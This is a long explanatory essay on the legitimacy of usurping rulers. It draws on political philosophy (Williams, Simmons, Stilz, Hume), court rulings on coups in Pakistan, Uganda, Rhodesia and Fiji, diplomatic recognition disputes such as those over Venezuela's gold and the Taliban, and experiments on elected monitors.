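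Williams cites Sparta as an example of rulers who made no attempt to meet the demand. During at least one period, Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on the Helots, an enslaved population, whenever they took office. They treated the Helots as enemies and so claimed no authority over them, although enslaving them surely violated their rights. The general, by contrast, claims authority when he calls resistance treason and puts resisters on trial, so he owes them a justification other than the force of his two brigades.

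The reason he gives is the false story of a stolen election, which many people believe only because he controls the state broadcaster. Williams held that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. He called this the critical theory principle and admitted that it is often hard to decide what power has "produced".

Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, thought this difficulty made the principle fail as a test of legitimacy. He read Williams as asking whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force, and argued that this question often has no definite answer. For example, a woman whom the regime indoctrinated at school would reject it in some versions of her life without the indoctrination and accept it in others. A belief is also not suspect just because a state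 school drilled it into her, since schools teach Boyle's law the same way. Newey suspected that people usually rely on their existing political views to decide whether acceptance is genuine. He used the term "power loop" for cases in which a ruler's attempt to justify itself also exercises its power over the audience, and so raises the question it is meant to settle.

Newey also doubted that legitimacy separates politics from war. During the Troubles in Northern Ireland, people disagreed about whether Irish republicans were at war with the British state or were a political minority within it, and that disagreement was itself political. Protesters who used the slogan "Not in my name" before the 2003 invasion of Iraq denied that the policy was legitimate, but they were still taking part in politics.

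These objections are serious for a regime that has run the schools for forty years, but much less so for a general who took power recently and is lying about ballots that an honest official could recount. Newey thought that deception and brute force were easy cases. If Williams's test does fail, two hostile claimants will probably never agree on whether the public has really accepted either of them, but it still wouldn't follow that power justifies itself.

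Williams wanted standards for rulers that come from politics itself rather than from a prior moral theory. This approach risks equating the right to rule with success in coercing people, a problem Sleat (2014) takes up in *Legitimacy in Realist Thought*. Williams avoided this by taking as an axiom that might does not imply right. His critics say he relied on moral claims after all. Hall (2015) replies in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand* that they have mischaracterized the demand. Aytac (2021) argues in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that the critical theory principle is in tension with Williams's own approach.

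### An annexation that goes well

Suppose the neighboring state annexes the mountain province overnight without killing anyone. It repairs the roads, pays the teachers on time and dismisses the judges who took bribes. A. John Simmons used a case like this against functionalists, who hold that a state is legitimate insofar as its rule is necessary for morally urgent ends such as order or basic justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it his Boundary Problem. The annexing state achieves those ends, but Simmons expects readers to feel that it has no right to govern the province. He concludes that a state needs the inhabitants' consent. He also compares the state to Amnesty International, which might use a person's money very well but cannot charge her membership dues unless she joins.

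Functionalists can share the feeling and explain it differently. Real annexations nearly always bring injustice and often violence, and readers may be assuming both in an example that is meant to exclude them. They may also be reacting to the seizure itself, which was probably wrong however well the new rulers behaved afterward.

A functionalist could also point out that the province already had a government that kept order and paid its teachers, though a little late, so the annexer's rule was not necessary for either purpose. This argument works on the day of the annexation, but a year later the old administration has gone and only the annexer can run the province. If necessity then gave the annexer a right to rule, any usurper could gain that right by destroying every alternative.

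Anna Stilz agrees with Simmons that good service is not enough, but she thinks the missing condition is affirmation rather than consent. In her view, people have an interest in living under institutions that in some way reflect their own judgments and priorities. Without this, large parts of their lives can come to seem hostile and beyond their grasp. So the population must affirm its participation in the political community and accept the community's basic procedures and values. Affirmation is an attitude, so nobody has to sign or promise anything. Giving an annexed province the vote might not secure it, since a province with a twentieth of the enlarged electorate could lose on every question it cared about.

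Stilz makes an exception for dissenters who reject basic justice or refuse to cooperate with any legitimate state. The government may override their priorities without moral loss, so a spiteful few cannot veto a just government. The encyclopedia's entry questions whether, given this exception, her affirmation condition adds anything to functionalism. If people can reasonably withhold affirmation only when the functionalist case for a state fails, Stilz and the functionalists will agree about every case. At best, affirmation would decide between governments equally justified on functionalist grounds.

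The people of the province seem to be a counterexample. They don't reject justice or cooperation, since they cooperated with their own government until last week and would willingly do so again. Even a tiebreaker would settle their case if the old government could govern about as well as the new one. It would also count against the general, who did not rescue the country from anarchy and took over ministries that were already working.

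### Whether long rule can earn a right

Hume replied to Locke in *Of the Original Contract* that almost every government in existence or on record began in usurpation, conquest or both. If a violent origin ruled out legitimacy, hardly anybody in history would have owed a government obedience. Hume found this absurd in *Of the objects of allegiance*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Roman emperors won and kept power by the sword for centuries, and he did not believe that the whole known world had owed allegiance to no one in all that time.

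Hume first asked why people should obey any government. He answered that society could not survive without one and that a government is useless if people disobey it. A promise to obey adds nothing, he thought, because the duty to keep promises rests on the same needs of society. The harder question is whom to obey. If everyone obeyed whichever ruler seemed best for the public, they would disagree and end up fighting, so they need a rule that identifies the ruler without requiring them to judge merit. Long possession is such a rule. Hume compared it with property. Almost every house or field was at some point acquired by fraud or injustice, but if a society traced each title back to its origin, nobody's property would be secure.

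Hume thought that a century is barely enough time to establish a new government's right to rule, though people quickly gain a right to a horse or a suit of clothes. He also thought that later rulers could strengthen a predecessor's title. Many people disputed William of Orange's claim when he took the English throne, but Hume thought that nobody should doubt it after three successors had ruled on the same basis.

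Hume denied that present possession or conquest is enough to override long possession and established law. Either can decide between otherwise equal claims to rule, and occasionally make up for a weaker one. On this view, a general who usurped power a few months ago has little claim against a president elected under the country's constitution. Hume also accepted that people may resist grievous tyranny.

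Custom can make a lasting ruler seem entitled to rule, but that explains only perceived legitimacy. Hume could easily infer actual legitimacy from this because he thought general opinion was the only standard for settling moral controversies. Anyone who disagrees needs another reason why years in office should change who has the right to rule.

Having held power for many years is, by itself, a poor reason to think a ruler has a right to it. Hume imagined a usurper whose troops are so well disciplined that nobody rebels or even murmurs for ten or twelve years, although the people abhor his treason. He used this case to argue that living quietly under a ruler is not consent. Rousseau remarked that dungeons are tranquil too, and it is hard to see why such quiet should give a ruler a right to rule.

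A better argument appeals to how circumstances tend to change over time. People sign leases, choose careers and have children in the expectation that the present courts will last. The ousted president's term runs out. Eventually, most of the people who would suffer in a restoration were born after the crime, and there may be nobody left with a better claim. These are good reasons not to start a war over the original crime. But they apply just as well to a regime that survives through its secret police, so they cannot be enough to establish a right to rule.

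Suppose two military governments have each ruled for thirty years, but only one lets newspapers criticize it, obeys court rulings that go against it, and finally holds an election it could lose. That government has a much better claim to rule. Locke's argument allows for this, because he holds that a conquered people lose their right to revolt once they have a government they willingly choose. He and Hume disagree mainly about the long period before that, when people have grown used to a ruler they had no say in choosing.

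### Reasons to comply with a usurper

A bus driver in the capital who thinks the general is a criminal still has to decide whether to stop at red lights, respect her neighbor's fence and pay the water bill. She has reasons besides fear to do so. She should stop at the lights because other drivers expect her to. As for the fence, functionalists argue that a state partly determines what justice requires by defining who owns what and which agreements count as contracts. If they are right, she would wrong her neighbor by ignoring the land registry, no matter who appointed the registrar.

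The water supply will not suffer noticeably if she alone refuses to pay. Christopher Wellman, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, thinks fairness still gives people in her position a reason to pay, because those who benefit from a reasonably just collective effort should do their share even if no single share makes a difference. Robert Nozick had objected to such arguments that if neighbors take turns entertaining everyone over a loudspeaker, someone who merely hears the broadcasts has no duty to take a turn. Functionalists reply that entertainment is optional, whereas nobody can live a satisfactory life without goods such as public order. Wellman was defending minimally just states, but his reasoning seems to apply also to the parts of a usurper's administration that are fair in themselves.

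None of this gives the general a right to the driver's obedience. She owes her payment to the other customers, and would owe it even if a charity ran the waterworks. Her reasons to comply also depend on what the general orders, and they don't extend to a decree that she report passengers who talk about the election. Fairness requires her to pay only a fair share, which could be less than the tax he demands, especially if much of the budget goes to the secret police. She also remains free to help remove him, provided she doesn't wreck services her neighbors depend on.

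### Different defects, different remedies

The president has the right to office but cannot get most orders followed in the capital. Another election would not solve this, because the customs officer would still hand the receipts to men with rifles. The president needs capacity, meaning garrisons that accept the president's orders, money to pay them, and a way to reach officials and protect those who obey. Publicizing the election result helps if it brings in any of these. If allies send troops after the president's term has ended, they will be arming someone who no longer has a right to office.

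The general has the capacity to rule but lacks a justification that he could honestly give his subjects. He may be unable to find one, since the facts about the vote are against him. Other people can then try to limit or remove him. Limits would confine him to tasks he has at least a liberty to perform, such as enforcing a curfew during looting. They would also include a fixed date for handing over power and judges he cannot dismiss.

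More capacity would make the general's defect worse. Suppose foreign donors, who see only a country with weak institutions, pay for ten thousand new police and a register of every citizen's address. The same gift might have let the president's legitimate government protect people it could not previously reach. The general can use it to coerce people in the mountain province who have so far escaped him, and he will no longer have to win over officials he used to need. Aid such as ambulances and vaccines is much safer because it saves lives and adds little to his ability to coerce, though he will probably take credit for it.

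Limiting or removing the general also takes power, and someone else has to hold that power. If a court orders him to hold an election by June but the court's bailiffs obey him, he can ignore the order and replace the judges.

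## Court decisions and diplomatic recognition: who counts as the government

Courts usually face the question of whether a general may rule when someone challenges a relative's imprisonment or a tax bill. The judge then has to decide whether the decree behind it is law. If she upholds the decree, she accepts a legal order created by a coup, but if she strikes it down, she depends on the general's own bailiffs to carry out her order. Foreign courts and ministries face a less dangerous version of the problem when two claimants send them conflicting instructions about the same embassy or bank account.

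Decisions by courts and foreign ministries are good evidence of the rules those institutions apply when one party has the right to rule and another has control. They are much weaker evidence of who has the moral right to rule. A court may call a regime lawful simply because nobody else is governing, and a ministry may recognize one because it wants a trade agreement.

### When success was enough

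On October 7, 1958, President Iskander Mirza annulled Pakistan's two-year-old constitution and declared martial law. The Supreme Court soon had to decide how this affected a murder case. According to its judgment in *Pakistan v Dosso* (1958), an official had used a frontier regulation to send the accused men to a Council of Elders, which found them guilty, and he then sentenced them to prison. A lower court had sided with the men because the regulation denied them the constitution's guarantee of equality before the law, which would no longer apply if the constitution had ceased to exist.

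Chief Justice Muhammad Munir ruled that the constitution no longer existed. Relying on Kelsen's theory, he held that an abrupt change that a constitution does not provide for is a revolution, and that a successful revolution destroys the old constitution and makes new law. His only test was whether the change had taken effect. The men lost their case on October 27, twenty days after the takeover. That same night General Ayub Khan, whom Mirza had put in charge of martial law, forced Mirza out of office, which was also lawful under Munir's test once it had taken effect.

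Twenty days is very little time to judge whether a takeover has succeeded. The ruling may even have helped it succeed, since any official waiting to see whether the new order would last now knew that the Supreme Court considered it lawful.

In February 1966, Uganda's prime minister, Milton Obote, announced that he was taking over all the powers of government, and in April he brought a new constitution to a parliament that soldiers had surrounded. Kirkby's *Inventing Necessity* reports that the opposition parties left in protest and the remaining members passed it by 55 votes to 4. Michael Matovu, a chief from the kingdom of Buganda who was detained under emergency rules, asked for his release. The judges decided that they first had to determine which constitution was in force. In *Uganda v Commissioner of Prisons, ex parte Matovu* (1967), the High Court of Uganda held that a victorious revolution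 had abolished the 1962 constitution and that Obote's was valid. Chief Justice Udo Udoma noted that the government was well established and had no rival.

Udoma also tried to keep the court out of politics. Chapter Four Uganda's *Political Question Doctrine in Uganda* quotes him as saying that the legality of the government was a political question for the executive and the legislature, but that judges could rule on the validity of the constitution. The distinction did little to help Obote's opponents, because he had used the new constitution to make his takeover legal. In *Ghosts & the Law*, Oloka-Onyango (2015) describes the political question doctrine as a ghost that has haunted Ugandan constitutional law ever since. Obote's army commander, Idi Amin, overthrew him in 1971.

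Pakistan's Supreme Court abandoned Munir's test on April 20, 1972. Asma Jilani had challenged the detention of her father, a politician, and Zarina Gauhar had challenged that of her husband, a newspaper editor. Both men had been detained under the martial law that General Yahya Khan proclaimed in 1969. The Supreme Court of Pakistan (1972) held that Yahya was a usurper and that the detentions were illegal. The judges thought Munir had misused Kelsen, who was explaining what a legal order needs in order to exist, not telling courts to recognize whoever had seized power as the government.

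The court's reasoning was brave, but by the time it ruled, Yahya could no longer do anything to the judges. He had resigned four months earlier, after losing a war and half the country.

### Rhodesia and the rival who has not given up

In November 1965, the white-minority government of Southern Rhodesia, led by Ian Smith, declared independence from Britain without its consent. A state of emergency was already in force, and the justice minister had used it to detain Daniel Madzimbamuto, according to Quimbee's *Madzimbamuto v. Lardner-Burke*. When the emergency expired, Smith's parliament renewed it. Madzimbamuto's wife, Stella, argued that the renewal was void because Britain had taken away that parliament's power to make laws.

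Most of the Rhodesian appeal judges upheld the detention. They thought the regime could do what a lawful government could have done because it was in control, though they did not call it lawful. Their own position was odd, because the governor had directed judges to maintain law and order and carry on with their normal tasks, according to the official report of the Privy Council's *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke* (1969).

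The Privy Council, a court in London that still heard appeals from Rhodesia, reversed the decision in July 1968. Lord Reid accepted that many lawful governments began in coups, and he saw no reason to disagree with the outcomes in Pakistan and Uganda. But Obote had no rival in Uganda, whereas Britain was still trying to regain control of Rhodesia, and nobody could be certain whether it would succeed. Lord Reid argued that if a usurper became the lawful ruler while the ousted government was still fighting back, that government would be opposing the lawful ruler merely by asserting its own right.

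The judgment freed nobody, because Smith's government ignored it. The Rhodesian courts soon declined to follow it, and two judges resigned in 1968 rather than serve the regime. Smith stayed in power for about another decade.

Lord Reid's rule protects an exiled president better than Munir's, because under it a general cannot become the lawful ruler just by holding the capital. But this protection lasts only while the president keeps trying to return. If the president stops, perhaps to spare the country a war, nothing else keeps the general's government unlawful.

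### Proof of acceptance in Fiji

In May 2000, gunmen led by George Speight stormed Fiji's parliament and took Prime Minister Mahendra Chaudhry and members of his cabinet hostage. Ten days later the military commander, Frank Bainimarama, assumed executive authority and abolished the 1997 constitution by decree. He secured the hostages' release in July and installed a civilian cabinet under Laisenia Qarase, but he did not return Chaudhry's government to office. Chandrika Prasad, a farmer who had lost his home after the coup, asked the High Court to declare that the constitution was still in force. The judge agreed, and the interim government appealed. Dziedzic (2019), in *Landmark and Limitations*, finds the appeal remarkable because the government was submitting its own legality to a court.

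In *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad* (2001), the Court of Appeal of Fiji held that the regime had to prove, to a high standard, that it was firmly in control, that it had no rival, and that people obeyed it out of acceptance rather than fear. A long time in power would help its case, though elections would help more.

The judges also held that a rival government did not need to be trying to retake power by force, which removed the incentive to keep fighting. Chaudhry's coalition said that it was willing to resume office and still had the support of at least 44 of the 71 members of the lower house, and some of its politicians had sued to restore the constitution. The court treated this as evidence that a rival government existed.

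The regime argued that people must have accepted it because government offices were working normally. The judges were not persuaded, since tax and land officials would have done the same work under either government. Prasad's lawyers filed five volumes of affidavits from trade unions, religious bodies and other groups that supported the constitution. Witnesses described how the regime had withdrawn the permit for a peace rally less than 48 hours beforehand, and had forbidden civil servants to wear blue in support of parliamentary democracy. Bans like these made the regime's case nearly impossible to prove, because people had a reason to keep quiet whether or not they accepted the regime.

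The organizations' affidavits could not establish what most Fijians wanted, because they were not a survey and many of these groups had campaigned against the regime. The regime lost because it had to prove that people accepted it and had offered little except statements by its own officials. The case would have been much closer if Prasad had carried the burden of proof.

Much of the test came from Grenada, where the appeal judge J. O. F. Haynes had ruled in the 1980s that a revolutionary government becomes lawful only if it is established without a rival, people obey it because they genuinely support it, and it is not oppressive or undemocratic. The Fijian judges thought the last condition might go too far, because it concerned a regime's legitimacy rather than its legality. They kept the requirement of support, so "acquiescence" in their judgment means more than going along with a ruler,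 and a regime's legal status in Fiji came to depend partly on its perceived legitimacy.

In 1989, a court in Lesotho required only that a government have control and general obedience. It accepted a military government that had taken power three years earlier, noting among other things that crowds had celebrated the coup. The armed forces overthrew that government in 1990, and the courts accepted its successor as well. The Fijian test makes it harder for each new coup to win court approval this way, but it also requires judges to assess public opinion using trial evidence.

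### What judges can do about an army

Prasad won on March 1, 2001, and according to Dziedzic the interim government largely accepted the decision. But Chaudhry did not return to office. The president dissolved parliament and called an election, which Qarase won. When a challenge to how the president had done this reached the Court of Appeal of Fiji, the respondents argued that the election had made the question moot. George Williams, one of Prasad's lawyers, later gave a lecture on the case under the title *The Case that Stopped a Coup*. The title is fair if it refers to the constitution, but the coup did remove the government.

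The judges had several advantages in 2001. Most of them had made their careers in New Zealand, Australia or Papua New Guinea, so they had less to fear from Fiji's army than local judges did. The regime's lawyer had also told them that the regime would do its best to return to constitutional government if they upheld the constitution.

Bainimarama took power in Fiji again in December 2006, this time from Qarase, and kept it. On April 9, 2009, the Court of Appeal held in *Qarase v Bainimarama* that his government was unlawful. The next day, the president abolished the constitution and dismissed every judge in the country.

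Court rulings that uphold coups are hard to interpret, because the judge may believe the legal argument or may think that a defiant ruling would get the court abolished and leave prisoners with nobody to hear them. Judges who would have ruled the other way may have already resigned, which lets the regime choose their replacements. The Rhodesian judge John Fieldsend rejected upholding a regime out of caution. He wrote that a court deterred by fear of failure merely acquiesces in illegality, and that nothing encourages instability more than telling plotters that the judges will support whoever wins.

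### When the acts of an unlawful regime stand

If a regime was never lawful, the marriages, divorces, criminal trials and land transfers conducted under it may be void. People who had no part in the coup would then lose their houses or find they are still married to a former spouse. Courts have generally avoided this by upholding routine acts while denying that the regime had any right to govern.

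After the Civil War, the US Supreme Court held in *Horn v Lockhart* (1873) that the ordinary acts of the Confederate states, such as enforcing contracts and settling estates, were generally valid as long as they did not undermine the national government or citizens' constitutional rights. An executor in the case had put an estate's money into Confederate bonds with a local court's approval. The Court refused to uphold that investment because it had helped pay for the rebellion.

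Lord Pearce proposed a similar rule in the Rhodesian case, and the Fijian judges adopted it. A court may recognize an act by those in control if the ordinary running of the state reasonably requires it, if it does not impair citizens' rights under the lawful constitution, and if it neither is intended to help the usurpation nor actually helps it. Registering a birth easily meets this test, but a decree giving the plotters immunity fails it. Acts between these extremes are harder to judge. Almost any tax, for example, helps pay for soldiers, and Lord Pearce himself dissented when the majority held Madzimbamuto's detention unlawful.

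Necessity can also justify emergency action that the constitution does not provide for. Haynes set strict conditions for this in Grenada. There must be an exceptional and urgent need to protect some vital function of the state, and no other reasonable course available. The action must go no further than the need requires, must not impair citizens' just rights or serve only to strengthen the revolution, and is justified only while the emergency lasts.

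The Grenadian defendants, charged with murdering Prime Minister Maurice Bishop and several ministers, argued that the High Court could not try them because Bishop's own revolutionary regime had created it. The appeal judges replied that necessity made the court temporarily valid, since otherwise no court could have tried anyone. In Fiji, the doctrine of necessity would have covered Bainimarama's curfews and roadblocks during the hostage crisis. It did not cover abolishing the constitution, because he could have restored order and then returned to it. A court could therefore uphold his curfews while refusing to recognize his cabinet as the government.

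Pakistan's judges were less careful with the doctrine. In July 1977, General Zia ul-Haq overthrew Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and Bhutto's wife, Nusrat, petitioned for the release of Bhutto and other leaders of their party. The Supreme Court allowed her to bring the case, but it upheld martial law as a temporary measure justified by necessity and let Zia amend the constitution. It also denied that its 1972 ruling had made every government of the preceding years illegal. Zia had promised elections within ninety days, but he ruled for eleven years, until his death in 1988.

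A court can also legalize a regime's early acts retroactively. In the Seychelles, a taxpayer argued that he owed nothing under decrees issued after a coup in 1977. The Court of Appeal held that the people had since accepted the new government, which made it legal from its first day. Under this reasoning, nobody could have known in 1977 whether the early decrees were law.

### Foreign governments and the test of control

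Recognition is a formal act by which one government treats another body as a state or as its government. It can determine who runs an embassy, who can borrow in a country's name and who can withdraw its money from foreign banks. For much of the past century, lawyers have disagreed about whether recognition should go to whoever is in control.

William Howard Taft, a former US president who was then chief justice, made the classic argument for control as the test of a government. Federico Tinoco had seized power in Costa Rica in January 1917 and ruled until August 1919. The government that followed annulled his contracts. Britain brought claims on behalf of a bank that had lent to his government and an oil company that held a concession from it. Costa Rica answered that Tinoco's government had never been lawful and that Britain had never recognized it.

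As sole arbitrator, Taft decided in 1923 that Tinoco's government could bind Costa Rica because it had been in peaceful control of the country. He treated other states' refusal to recognize a government as evidence about whether it had control. The evidence was weak in Tinoco's case, since President Woodrow Wilson and others had refused mainly because of how he took power. Taft also considered it irrelevant that Tinoco had broken the old constitution. Even so, the claims largely failed. The oil concession did not comply with Tinoco's own constitution, and the bank had paid out money that it should have known was for Tinoco and his brother as they prepared to leave the country.

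Under Taft's rule, foreign lenders and governments have somebody to deal with and don't have to investigate how each ruler came to office. But the philosopher Thomas Pogge has pointed out that if whoever controls a country can borrow in its name, the people may have to repay a dictator's loans, and ambitious officers have another reason to attempt a coup.

In 1980, Britain announced that it would stop recognizing governments and recognize only states, so its courts had to decide for themselves who governed a country. *Republic of Somalia v Woodhouse Drake and Carey* (1992) concerned a cargo of rice that Somalia had bought before its government collapsed in January 1991. Fighting prevented the ship from unloading in Mogadishu, so the cargo was sold elsewhere and the proceeds were held by an English court. An interim government formed at a conference in Djibouti claimed the money.

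The judge, Sir John Hobhouse, considered whether the claimant was the constitutional government, how much stable administrative control it had over the territory, and what dealings the British government had with it. In marginal cases he would also consider how widely other states recognized it. The interim government did not control even the whole of the capital, and Britain did not deal with it as a government. A conference abroad and some foreign support could not make up for such a lack of control, so Hobhouse refused to release Somalia's money to it. He did not release the money to any of the armed factions either.

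### Venezuela's gold in London

In February 2019, Britain made an exception to its policy when the foreign secretary recognized Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's legislature, as interim president. Nicolás Maduro controlled the country's ministries, army and central bank, but Britain and many other countries regarded his reelection as fraudulent. Maduro and Guaidó each appointed a board of the central bank. According to the UK Supreme Court (2021), the boards gave conflicting instructions about reserves in the Bank of England's vaults and another $120 million or so held by court-appointed receivers.

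On the criteria from the Somali case, Maduro would have had a much stronger claim to be in control than Guaidó. The judges never reached those criteria because they applied the one voice principle, under which English courts must accept the executive's statement about who is a foreign head of state. The UK Supreme Court said Britain had clearly recognized Guaidó, which necessarily meant that it did not recognize Maduro. It rejected an appeal court's view that Britain might regard Guaidó as president by right while accepting Maduro as president in fact, and said the distinction between these two kinds of recognition was unlikely to be useful in English courts any longer.

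So recognition outweighed control, but the judges declined to consider whether Guaidó had the better right to rule. They also sent the case back to a lower court to decide what effect to give Venezuelan judgments that had annulled Guaidó's appointments.

Recognition helped Guaidó only outside Venezuela. It kept the gold from Maduro, but it did not give Guaidó control of any ministry. Regional forces had intervened to install the election winner in Gambia, but no foreign army did the same for Guaidó. Venezuela's opposition dissolved his interim government at the start of 2023, and the gold stayed in the vault.

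Events in 2026 further complicated the question of who had the right to govern Venezuela. On January 3, US forces captured Maduro and took him to the United States, where he was jailed. Two days later his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. The pro-government Orinoco Tribune's *US Recognition to Help Venezuela Recover its Right to Life* (2026) reports that President Trump announced US recognition of the Venezuelan government in March and that the State Department notified a federal court in New York. The United States thus recognized Rodríguez's government while she maintained that Maduro was still the legitimate president.

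Britain did not follow at first. City AM's *Future of Bank of England's Venezuelan gold back in spotlight* reported in January that Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper had told Parliament Britain would keep withholding recognition to press for a transition to democracy. Other governments have been more willing to deal with Caracas. The ambassadors of the European Union, Switzerland, Egypt and Vietnam presented their credentials there on October 28, according to Infobae's *Venezuela recibió las cartas credenciales de los embajadores de la Unión Europea* (2026). Accepting the acting president's invitation to present credentials treats her government as the one that receives ambassadors, though it falls far short of endorsing how she came to office.

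The gold was still in London at the end of October. *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London* (Martinez, 2026) puts it at 31 tonnes, worth about $4 billion, and *Venezuela Orders Action to Win Back Gold* (Martinez, 2026) reports that Caracas had told its foreign ministry and attorney general to press for its return. In August, after two weeks of US-brokered talks, the government and the opposition had agreed to seek the gold together and use it for rebuilding after the June earthquakes, according to Euronews' *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn* (2026). The agreement cannot settle who should govern Venezuela, but that question matters much less to what happens to the gold if both sides want it used for the same purpose.

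### Control without recognition in Afghanistan

The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 and soon controlled nearly all of Afghanistan. By Taft's standard, they were its government. No state formally recognized them as such until Russia did in July 2025. No other state had followed by the end of that year, although China had accepted a Taliban ambassador and several countries had let Taliban diplomats take over Afghan embassies. Diplomats of the fallen republic still held Afghanistan's seat at the United Nations.

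Western governments that withheld recognition cited the Taliban's treatment of women and girls, who were barred from secondary schools, universities and most jobs, and the absence of other groups from the government. Hardly anyone withheld it because they doubted the Taliban's control. Foreign governments could offer recognition in return for concessions. The Taliban have not reopened the schools to get it, which suggests that they either value recognition less than outsiders hoped or can get most of its benefits without it.

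American courts have faced a problem much like the one in London. Families of people killed in the September 11, 2001, attacks had won judgments against the Taliban and wanted to collect from about $3.5 billion that the Afghan central bank held in New York. In February 2023, a federal judge refused to let them. To treat the money as the Taliban's, he would have had to find that the Taliban were the government of Afghanistan, and he held that only the president could decide that.

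### Territory taken by force

States may choose whether to recognize a government because it has control, but international law no longer gives them that choice over conquered territory. The rule developed from a note that the US secretary of state, Henry Stimson, sent to Japan and China in January 1932, after Japan had occupied Manchuria. He said that the United States would not recognize arrangements brought about by violating the 1928 pact in which states had renounced war. The UN Charter later prohibited the use of force against another state's territory, and in 1970 the General Assembly declared that no state should recognize the acquisition of territory by the threat or use of force as lawful.

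The duty requires a state not to recognize the new situation as lawful and not to help maintain it. If the neighboring state annexes the mountain province, other governments should not sign treaties that treat the province as the neighbor's or open consulates there with the neighbor's permission, even if the annexer repairs the roads and pays the teachers on time. The legal result matches Simmons's verdict on the annexation, but it does not depend on whether the inhabitants have consented. A fair vote to join the annexer would not undo the invasion, and few people would trust a vote held under the annexer's military control.

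The International Court of Justice also made an exception for everyday acts when it advised in 1971 that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal. It told other states not to treat South Africa's acts there as valid, except for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring those would harm only the inhabitants.

States do not always comply with the duty not to recognize annexation by force. The Security Council declared Iraq's annexation of Kuwait void in 1990, and a military coalition reversed it within months. In March 2014, the General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to call on states not to recognize any change in the status of Crimea, but Russia kept the peninsula. The United States recognized Israel's sovereignty over the Golan Heights in 2019, although Israel had captured the area in war and the Security Council had declared its annexation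 void.

Refusing recognition can still matter a great deal if states persist in it. The Soviet Union absorbed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and the United States never accepted this as lawful. For half a century, Latvian and Lithuanian diplomats kept their legations open in Washington and Estonia's kept a consulate general open in New York, though they had no power at home. When Soviet control collapsed in 1991, the three countries could say that they were resuming an independence the occupation had interrupted, rather than breaking away as new states, and most Western governments already agreed.

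## Experiments and surveys: measuring legitimacy without a fight

The judges in Fiji needed to know whether people had accepted the regime, and much of their evidence came from its opponents. Social scientists can get better evidence by asking thousands of people what they think of their government, or by paying volunteers to play a game in which one player has power over the others. The games mostly support Hume and Weber, who thought that rulers get more obedience when people believe in their right to rule, although the effects were modest and the stakes low. Measuring that belief before a crisis is much harder, especially where criticizing the government can get people arrested.

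### An election among Ugandan farmers

Comparing countries is a poor way to find out whether electing a ruler makes people more willing to obey him. Elected governments also tend to be richer and have better courts, and people may obey them for those reasons. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) avoided this problem in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* by holding elections inside an experiment. Grossman's dissertation, *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations* (2011), describes an experiment of this design with 1,543 members of 50 farmer associations in rural Uganda.

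The farmers played in groups of about ten, for six rounds. In each round, every player received ten coins, together worth about half a day's wage, and secretly decided how many to put in a common pot. The researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally among the players. In a group of ten, a player who puts in one coin gets back only a fifth of a coin, so each player earns most by putting in nothing. But if all ten put in nothing, they earn ten coins each, half of what they would earn by putting in everything.

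Some groups played all six rounds this way. In the others, one player became a monitor after the second round and could spend a coin to take three coins from anyone who had contributed too little. Monitors no longer paid into the pot or received a share of it, so they lost money whenever they punished someone. A lottery picked the monitor in some of these groups, and the players elected one by secret ballot in others.

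Over the last four rounds, players with a randomly chosen monitor contributed 15 percent more than players with none, and players with an elected monitor contributed 25.4 percent more. Groups with elected monitors therefore contributed 9 percent more than groups with random ones. Most of this difference was already present in the third round, before any monitor had punished anyone. Players who lost coins to an elected monitor raised their next contribution by almost a full coin, compared with 0.57 of a coin for players punished by a random one.

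Grossman attributes the difference to legitimacy, and two findings count against an alternative explanation, that voters simply chose better monitors. Voters favored men, the wealthy and the educated, but players did not contribute more under monitors with those traits. The elected monitors had also been less generous than the randomly chosen ones before taking office, contributing about 3.5 coins in the second round compared with about 5.

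It is harder to rule out that players expected elected monitors to be stricter. Grossman compared pairs of monitors who faced similar contributions and found that the elected ones did not punish significantly more often. In the third round, though, the lowest contribution that elected monitors left unpunished averaged almost four coins, compared with about three for randomly chosen monitors. A selfish player who expected this would have contributed more under an elected monitor to avoid a fine. Grossman considers the evidence of stricter enforcement weak, and the gap had closed by the sixth round, but some of the 9 percent may still come from players trying to avoid fines.

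Even if the whole difference between the two kinds of monitor was due to legitimacy, the lottery winners got more than half of the increase that the elected monitors got, with only the power to fine. The players could not refuse a fine, because the researchers collected it. The vote therefore added to a power that both kinds of monitor already had. The experiment did not include an elected monitor without that power, whose position would have been closer to that of the president in the hotel.

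Grossman also looked at how the farmers behaved outside the game. Their associations get better prices by selling coffee in bulk, but a member who needs cash may prefer to sell to a passing trader. Members who knew how their association had elected its manager were 12.4 percentage points more likely to sell through it, after allowing for factors such as education and harvest size. This fits the result of the game but is weaker evidence, because members who sell through the association also have more chances to learn how it works.

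### Who helps the enforcer

Most enforcers depend on people who could get in their way. When the general's men chase a customs officer through a market, the stallholders can point out where he went or send them down the wrong alley. Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2015) built this choice into a laboratory game in *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority*. Players decided how much to contribute to a common fund, and an authority could then choose one of them to punish. The others could help or hinder the authority, and the experimenters used that choice to measure its legitimacy.

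Players who could see clearly what the authority was doing were more willing to help it if it earned a fixed salary than if it kept the penalties it collected. This held even after the experimenters accounted for what each player stood to gain or lose. When they made the authority's decisions harder to observe, support for salaried authorities fell, but support for those that kept the penalties did not. Perhaps people credit a salaried authority with being impartial only when they can check.

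*Punishment*, a review of how people in different societies use penalties, describes a similar experiment in Liberia, where punishment by leaders increased cooperation when they received a flat fee but not when they profited from punishing. The general could apply this result cheaply by paying his customs officers a salary and forbidding them to keep a cut. Many traders might then resist the officers less, although his claim to office would be no better.

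Legitimacy is difficult to isolate in such experiments because, as Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2022) point out in *Identifying legitimacy*, whatever changes people's inner motives to comply usually changes their material incentives too. An officer who keeps the fines he collects seems less legitimate, but he also has a reason to fine innocent people, and bystanders may obstruct him for fear of being fined next.

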